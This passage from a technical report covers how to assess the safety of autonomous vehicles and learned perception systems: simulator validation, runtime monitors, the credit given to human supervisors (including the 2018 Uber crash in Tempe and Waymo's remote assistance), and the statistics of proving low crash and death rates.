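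SMIRK's results give an idea of the size of the effect. Its miss rate was 0.17%. If frames were independent, two or more misses in a run of five frames would occur about 10 × 0.0017² of the time, or 0.003%. Borg and colleagues measured 0.24%, about 80 times that rate. They had set a limit on this rate, and SMIRK met it.

Frames from the same encounter are correlated, so they also provide less evidence than independent frames would. If a test has *n* frames, with *m* from each encounter and a correlation *ρ* between them, it provides about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent frames. For 10,000 frames from 200 encounters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10,000 / 25.5, or about 390. A regulator should ask for results per encounter and the longest run of misses.

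### What a simulator can and can't show

A simulator can put a virtual child in front of a truck 10,000 times without hurting anyone. It can repeat an encounter exactly while changing only the angle of the sun, and it labels every image correctly because it generated the people in the scene. Tests on real roads and in real warehouses have none of these advantages, and the most dangerous situations are the ones test drivers should create least often.

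The simulator's results are only as reliable as its resemblance to the real place. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator may need its own approval process. The basic check is to run the same tests in the simulator and on a track, and to replay encounters recorded on the road to see whether the software reacts as it did then. Engineers should decide beforehand how much the results may differ, and use tests that nobody used to tune the simulator.

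A simulator can agree with real tests in most runs and still miss every failure. If a truck approaches a crouching dummy 100 times in the real hall and stops 95 times, a simulated truck that stops every time agrees with it in 95% of the runs. Comparing the distance at which the camera first recognises the dummy is more informative, because every successful run then yields a measurement. If the average is 6 metres in the hall and 9 in the simulator, the simulator overestimates the camera's range, even when both trucks stop. Good agreement in a clean hall is also weak evidence of good agreement in a steamy one.

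Testing a network in the same simulator used to train it gives the most misleading results. SMIRK located pedestrians with a median error of 1 centimetre and a maximum of 12.7, against a limit of 50. But the simulator showed only one road user at a time, with a few types of figure, overhead sun and a clean camera. Any difference between simulated and real people affected the training and test images alike, so the test couldn't reveal it. Borg and colleagues warn that the limits of synthetic data are especially serious for objects other than people.

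The same problem can occur on a smaller scale. In the stop-sign example, the team uses artificial images to make up for a lack of heavy-rain photographs. It would be sensible to save some real heavy-rain photographs for verification, in case the network has only learned to cope with artificial rain.

### What the newer standards add

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the industry's existing standards on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies to AI. It adds a model of how errors arise in a learned component that developers use to derive safety requirements. It also covers safety analysis of the data set, comparison of virtual with physical tests, and confidence in the software used for training. But ISO says applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. A developer who follows the document still has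 to justify what level of performance is enough, so an official can't tell from compliance how well a particular camera works.

Aviation rules for trained components are not yet final. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. The specifications cover networks that learn from data with or without labels. EASA will address generative AI and systems that learn by trial and reward later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

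EASA suggests that authorities ask how the applicant chose and labelled the data, and whether the tests include abnormal and extreme conditions. It also says that an AI tool, such as a program that labels training images, may not need approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on unchecked output in safety work, the tool needs scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

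### A simple monitor, and what it can see

Some failures will remain however good the tests are, so developers can add a runtime monitor, a simple form of the conventional overruling software mentioned earlier. Engineers can verify the monitor by traditional methods because it is short and has no learned parts.

On the truck, the monitor could use the laser scanner to measure the distance *d* to the nearest object in or beside the truck's path, and limit the speed accordingly. With a reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the highest speed from which the truck can stop in time is *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*). With the earlier figures for a dry floor, the limit at 1 metre is 1 m/s. The truck would stop short of the crouching picker even if the camera labelled the picker as goods, because the monitor doesn't use the label.

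A monitor that stops the truck for any obstacle would also stop it for every carton left on the floor. The owner would soon ask for one that lets the truck pass close to goods but not people. That monitor would have to rely on the camera's label, so if the camera mislabelled a picker as goods, the safeguard would fail too. The camera's confidence score is a poor substitute for an independent check because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training.

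A separate sensor helps only with what it can detect. The beam of the truck's scanner passes above anyone lying on the floor, so a monitor that relies on it would not protect them. An assessor should therefore trace each dangerous error back to the sensors and check whether the monitor would receive the same wrong information.

When the monitor intervenes, it must also move the machine toward the safer action. In SMIRK, the radar first detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, and the network then classifies it as a pedestrian or not. The autoencoder and a set of simple rules (for example, that people don't fly) can only block braking, so they can prevent false alarms but can't trigger braking for a pedestrian the network has missed.

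Borg and colleagues chose this design because they judged that a driver could brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK missed, but could not counteract sudden braking for nothing. On that view, 431 fewer false detections justify 20 more misses. The driverless pallet truck has nobody to brake, so the same monitor would make the pickers less safe. Even in the car, this reasoning depends on the driver watching the road.

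## Deciding how much credit to give human supervision

Many risk assessments, like SMIRK's, count a person as a protective layer that catches the machine's mistakes.

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and each failure causes harm unless a supervisor catches it. If the supervisor catches 90% of the failures, harm occurs once in 10,000 hours. If long quiet periods reduce the supervisor's attention and they catch only 50%, harm occurs once in 2,000 hours. An assessor who accepts the 90% figure without evidence could therefore underestimate the rate of harm by a factor of five, or by a factor of ten if the supervisor catches nothing.

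### What the supervisor needs

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what to do, have time to do it, and have a control that works. If each of these four conditions is met 95% of the time when the earlier ones are met, the supervisor prevents harm in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of failures. To reach 90%, each condition has to be met about 97.4% of the time.

How much credit supervision deserves also depends on the hazard, so the assessor should decide it separately for each one. Suppose somebody in a control room watches the pallet truck on a screen and has a stop button. The truck should start braking 2.5 m from the crouching picker, and it needs 1.9 m to stop. If it doesn't brake, the supervisor has 0.6 m of travel, or 0.4 seconds, to notice and press the button, which hardly anyone could do. The same supervisor has minutes to move a truck that has stopped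 in front of a fire exit.

### Why the layers are not independent

Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the supervisor's miss rate assumes that the machine is no more likely to fail when the supervisor is struggling. But the same conditions often affect both. Suppose the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and low sun dazzles both the camera and the supervisor for 10% of working hours. The supervisor catches 95% of failures in good light and 45% in glare, which averages 90% over the day. But if 70% of the failures happen in glare, the supervisor catches only 60% of them (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45%). That leaves one harm in 2,500 hours, four times as many as the simple multiplication predicts.

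A more reliable machine can also make its supervisor less reliable. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year sees two failures a year. If the developer cuts the rate to one in 10,000 hours, the supervisor sees one every five years. If the supervisor then catches only 50% of failures instead of 90%, harm falls from once in 10,000 hours to once in 20,000, so a tenfold improvement in the machine has only halved the harm.

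Engineers can also make the machine less safe because they count on the human supervisor, as Uber did before the death of Elaine Herzberg.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 44 mph. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

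| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
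| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. According to the board, the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, contrary to some accounts that it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met people doing that.

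Uber had disabled or limited the braking in two ways. One was to switch off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

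Uber had also restricted its system because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up too quickly, the system did nothing for one second and did not alert the operator. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits after that second, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It never braked hard just to make a crash less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the full braking force had applied immediately. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

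The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. She had a working control but didn't notice the danger in time, and the alarm came far too late to help.

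Uber already had evidence of this risk. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

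The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

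### Attention and takeover in experiments

The NTSB concluded from research in several industries that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they do worse when failures are rare. Developers therefore can't dismiss the Tempe operator as simply a bad employee.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 24 times an hour. They had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for, but they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

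In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while supervising an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges did much better, so a supervisor's other duties matter a great deal. Neither experiment put anyone in danger, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

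In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car asks them to. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. At 70 mph, a car covers about 140 m in 4.6 seconds and 800 m in 26.

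*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, so a test that repeats the same emergency will make drivers look faster than they are. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, but the Tempe operator got her alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

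Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers. In the combined studies, times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some individuals may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and have the usual long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). A car that gives 4 seconds' warning would then leave about one driver in five too little time.

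A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Liang (2025) cites the finding that drivers with more time generally take longer to resume control but do it better.

### Supervising a fleet from a distance

Remote staff can advise driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 such agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents answer questions that the cars send but don't monitor the cars continuously, and a car can reject an answer.

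This kind of supervision avoids the problem of long, dull watching, but it can catch a failure only when the car's software flags the situation as doubtful. A risk assessment should therefore give it no credit for cases where the software confidently labels a pedestrian as something else.

An agent can also introduce a mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then sent an agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the agent's mistake may not be unusual. But in this case the car would have been safer without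 the advice.

The incident also casts doubt on what seven companies told the US Senate. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor out-of-date pictures, both possibilities raised by the senator's staff, seems an obvious explanation for the Austin incident, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's typical one-way delay within the US is 0.15 seconds, which matters little for a stationary bus. The more serious problem is that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Without that number and the share of wrong answers, outsiders can't work out how much this layer of supervision reduces risk.

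A single event can also overload the whole layer of human supervision. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but some first requested confirmation from human agents. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the spike in requests caused a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it threatened the cars' link to the agents while requests were spiking.

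Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, the agents get 50 questions a minute and can easily keep up. If 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Answering in order may not clear the road, because stranded robotaxis can block each other, as some have done. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that such blockages are hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately.

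Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. An assessor who examined only the cars would have missed such a failure.

### Does requiring a human reduce the risk?

The best argument for mandatory human oversight is that people can respond to hazards nobody listed. A person who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows not to drive into it. Requiring oversight also ensures that somebody has the authority to stop the machine. The board's findings on Tempe partly support this argument. The board didn't conclude that safety operators were useless, and it welcomed Uber's decision after the crash to restore the second operator and monitor operators' attention in real time.

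Critics reply that requiring human oversight can move the blame without reducing the risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human supervisor a "moral crumple zone" when they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule, but Uber had chosen a design that relied on one person's unbroken attention, and punishing her did not make that design safer.

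Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He would require evidence that the oversight works before an agency can rely on it. That seems the right approach for machines too, whether or not the law requires a person to be present. The assessor should start by giving the supervisor no credit and add it only as the developer produces evidence. If the risk is tolerable only with a supervisor who catches 90% of failures, that supervisor is a safety-critical component, and the developer should test the supervision as thoroughly as any other such component.

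### What an assessor should ask for

The most direct evidence comes from staged failures. On a closed track or in a simulator, the developer makes the system fail without warning and counts how often ordinary operators prevent the harm. If they catch all 29 failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the catch rate under those conditions is above 90%. If they miss two, the assessor needs 61 trials to support the same claim. The trials should involve many operators, since 29 successes by one alert person are little evidence of how well other operators would do.

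The conditions matter as much as the count. Operators should face the failures late in a normal shift, while doing their usual other duties, and in the light and weather where the software does worst. Even then, the test will probably overstate how well operators handle real failures. One staged failure per eight-hour shift is 125 times as frequent as a real failure every 1,000 hours, and people who expect a test are more attentive.

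The assessor should compare operators' slowest responses with the time each hazard allows. Response time starts at the alarm, if there is one. Otherwise it includes the time the operator takes to notice the problem, so takeover studies that begin with an alert don't apply. Someone should also test the stop button while the main computer is frozen and while the network is down.

For remote staff, the useful figures are requests per vehicle-hour, the share answered wrongly, and the longest waits during the busiest hour on record. A developer can measure wrong answers by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the requests, including scenes of school buses with their lights flashing. It can also rehearse a citywide outage in simulation.

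Evidence from trials also goes out of date as people get used to the machine, so the assessor needs records from normal operation. Uber had the cameras for this but seldom looked at the footage. A random sample of recordings would show how often operators look away, which a review prompted by complaints can't do. A regulator can write the tested conditions into the permit, such as two people in each car, a limit on hours (after the crash, Uber set a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat) or a maximum number of vehicles per remote agent. If the developer later wants one person to do the work of two, the tests with two people no longer justify the credit given to supervision.

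## Estimating how often serious harm will happen

The calculations about supervisors assumed a failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, but an assessor needs evidence for that rate. Engineers can estimate a switch's failure rate by testing a thousand copies and counting the failures. The most direct evidence for a whole autonomous system is a long period of real use with few or no serious accidents, so the assessor has to work out how long that period must be.

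### The rule of three

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant average rate of *p* per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A clean record is convincing only if a car with an unacceptable rate would probably not have achieved it. If *p* is an unacceptable rate, and we allow a 5% chance that a car with that rate gets a clean record, then *pn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so a convincing record needs about 3/*p* miles without a death.

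After that distance without a death, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. This means a car with a rate of *p* or more would drive that far without a death at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean the car is 95% likely to be safe enough, because that also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test.

The rule is easy to satisfy when the limit on the failure rate is fairly high. Showing that the pallet truck fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of operation without such a failure. Ten trucks could complete those hours in 38 eight-hour shifts each.

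Road deaths are much rarer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that test cars would need to drive 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years. By March 2026, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), and could cover the distance in 16 months. But those cars were already carrying passengers, so proving such a low death rate before release is still very hard.

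Every death along the way increases the distance needed to show that a car is safer than the human average:

| Deaths so far | Distance needed | At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 578 million miles |
| 3 | 7.8/*p* | 711 million miles |

Small improvements are harder to demonstrate than large ones. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the safer cars. Chance can easily change a count of 43 by 10, so over a shorter distance an assessor couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

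Estimating how often a frequent harm happens takes far less driving than estimating how often a rare one does. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) quotes an earlier estimate that an automated car would need to drive 300 million miles to show with 99% confidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but only 725,000 miles to show that it has fewer crashes of any kind.

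### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers had this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can demonstrate the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. To show that a program fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to reach that total, and nobody could change the program in that time.

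Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual hardware shortcut of multiplying the failure probabilities of several less reliable versions, because at such low rates engineers can't test whether the versions fail independently.

The death rate of human drivers is a less extreme target. At 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3 million hours. Testing for that rate takes roughly a 300th as long as testing for one in a billion hours. A large fleet can therefore produce useful evidence about road deaths, but only after several years of service.

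### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the driving began, such as the results of checking a simple braking monitor. Bayesian methods include this knowledge. The assessor states how probable each possible failure rate seemed before the test (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the test results. However, few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. When there have been few deaths or none, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have made up.

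Conservative Bayesian inference requires less input from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for cars. The assessor states only the lowest death rate that is physically possible and how confident they are that the car has met an engineering goal. The lowest possible rate is above zero because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. In the paper's example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the lowest possible rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Many priors fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

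If nobody has died, the least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt on a car that is only just worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to detect by test driving. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal has odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, they need odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes (ln 2.1)/*p*, or about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance.

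An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9. The odds then have to increase by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles of driving. The method needs less driving than the rule of three only if the assessor starts with more than about 50% confidence.

After a single death, the same formula gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the assessor who began with 90% confidence. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal now has the lowest death rate the assessor allows, one in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. If the assessor can justify a higher minimum, such as one death in 100 billion miles, the distance falls to about 710 million miles. The minimum makes no practical difference until somebody dies, so an official should ask the assessor to justify it before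 then.

The official should also ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Engineers may have such records for a simple braking monitor, but they have far fewer for a learned component.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless mileage, covering 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies 3 crashes instead of about 58.

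Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it a good deal. If rare events happen independently, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% range). If 58 is exactly right, the true reduction is therefore between roughly 85% and 99%. Waymo's earlier release, covering 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also works out to 3 crashes. The count didn't rise over the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 20 more crashes.

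The count of 3 may be incomplete. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report records a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Its Phoenix figures work out to one such crash. But a motorcyclist died in a crash with a Waymo car in Tempe, a Phoenix suburb, in September 2025. In June 2026, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, another suburb, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Phoenix count can't include both crashes. One possible reason is that the police judged the SUV driver's injuries less severe. Even if the true total were 6, the reduction would still be between about 77% and 96%.

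Crashes aren't always independent. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes how a car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 and pushed it into another Waymo. One person had life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so this one event could add two to its total.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's researchers largely built the benchmark themselves, from police records and traffic estimates. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. But Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, said he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicle safety (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

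Six months later, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). People don't report around half of all crashes to the police, but robotaxi companies have had to report even scrapes to the federal government. The researchers therefore read Waymo's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (range 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the accounts of the crashes.

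The two groups' figures for human drivers are also worth comparing. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report. The table makes the same correction to the IIHS figures by dividing them by 0.68:

| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Teoh and colleagues | After correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
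| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The figures agree closely for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high. The main reason is probably that the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo has a good reason to make this adjustment, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. But the adjustment also means that the benchmark changes when the cars' driving shifts between districts. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes was 0.44 per million miles in an earlier release and 0.39 in the June data.

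The size of the adjustment matters because San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 expected serious crashes. If the benchmark for serious crashes there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall from 58 to 35. Waymo's reduction would then fall from 95% to 91%, and the bottom of the range from 85% to 75%. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high overall before chance could plausibly explain the whole difference.

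Some other choices in the comparison work against Waymo. The benchmark for serious crashes isn't corrected for under-reporting, so human drivers may look slightly safer than they are. The comparison also counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

Waymo's cars are newer than average, which could explain part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference. There is no similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, who are the standard in British law, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

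### Deaths

At the rate RAND used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by January 2026. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The second was the Tempe crash. According to the report filed with NHTSA, the motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and fell into the road. Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) reports that another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off. Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash.

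Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. That is almost the same as the rate for human drivers, which Goodall gives as one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles in 2009. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's rate is higher than the American average of one death in about 80 million miles. But that average counts deaths, while Waymo's total counts every fatal crash that any of its cars was in. When two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash, but the national figures count one death.

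The IIHS data provide a more local benchmark. In the areas where Waymo operated, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have been in about three fatal crashes over Waymo's first 127 million miles and about six by June 2026. If Waymo's count had still been two in June, the chance of having so few at the average rate would have been about 6%. That would be encouraging, but just short of the usual 95% standard.

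Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. For now it combines deaths with serious injuries, and it says it plans to report them separately later. Combining them is normal in road-safety research, but an official should still ask for the number of deaths. If Waymo's 3 serious crashes include both fatal ones, two-thirds of those crashes killed someone.

### Empty cars and slow streets

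A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of fairly serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to everyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries. This is strong evidence that Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from empty seats.

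The record is less informative about other kinds of road. Waymo excludes freeways from both its own crash figures and the human benchmark, and its five areas have no significant snowfall. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo partly adjusts for this by weighting its benchmark towards the places where it drives, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are yearly averages. A regulator in a snowy city, or one considering a permit for freeways, would need more evidence.

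### What one software version can prove

Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of its software. Philip Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too little in each part to draw conclusions, and that researchers also group different versions of automatic emergency braking when they study it. The company says it tests each new version of its software before release.

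Suppose one version drives 24 million miles, about six weeks' driving for the fleet in March 2026. At the rates in the June data, we would expect these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Average human driver | Waymo's average |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 90 | 16 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 39 | 7 |
| Serious injury or death | 5.1 | 0.3 |

If the version has no serious crashes, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the version's serious crash rate is at least 42% below the human benchmark. With one serious crash, the developer can only claim that the rate is at least 8% below the benchmark, and with two, it can't claim that the rate is below the benchmark at all. Driving this distance without a death would prove very little, since it would only rule out death rates more than 11 times the human rate.

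It is even harder to show that the new version is as good as the old one. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would rise from about 0.3 to 0.5, and there would still be a 59% chance of seeing none. Injury crashes are more useful, because chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a rise from 16 to 32. An official should therefore ask for the number of injury crashes for each software version as well as the overall total.

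Engineers can carry over some confidence from the old version only if they have good reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. A completely new car in which the assessor had 90% confidence would need only 69 million, because a 20% doubt about the update is larger than a 10% doubt about the design.

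### Other operators

Waymo's crash record is not evidence about other companies' cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that American operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The IIHS study found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage those counts don't show which company was safer.

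*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco up to August 2023 with those of Uber drivers in the same city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was higher, although the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

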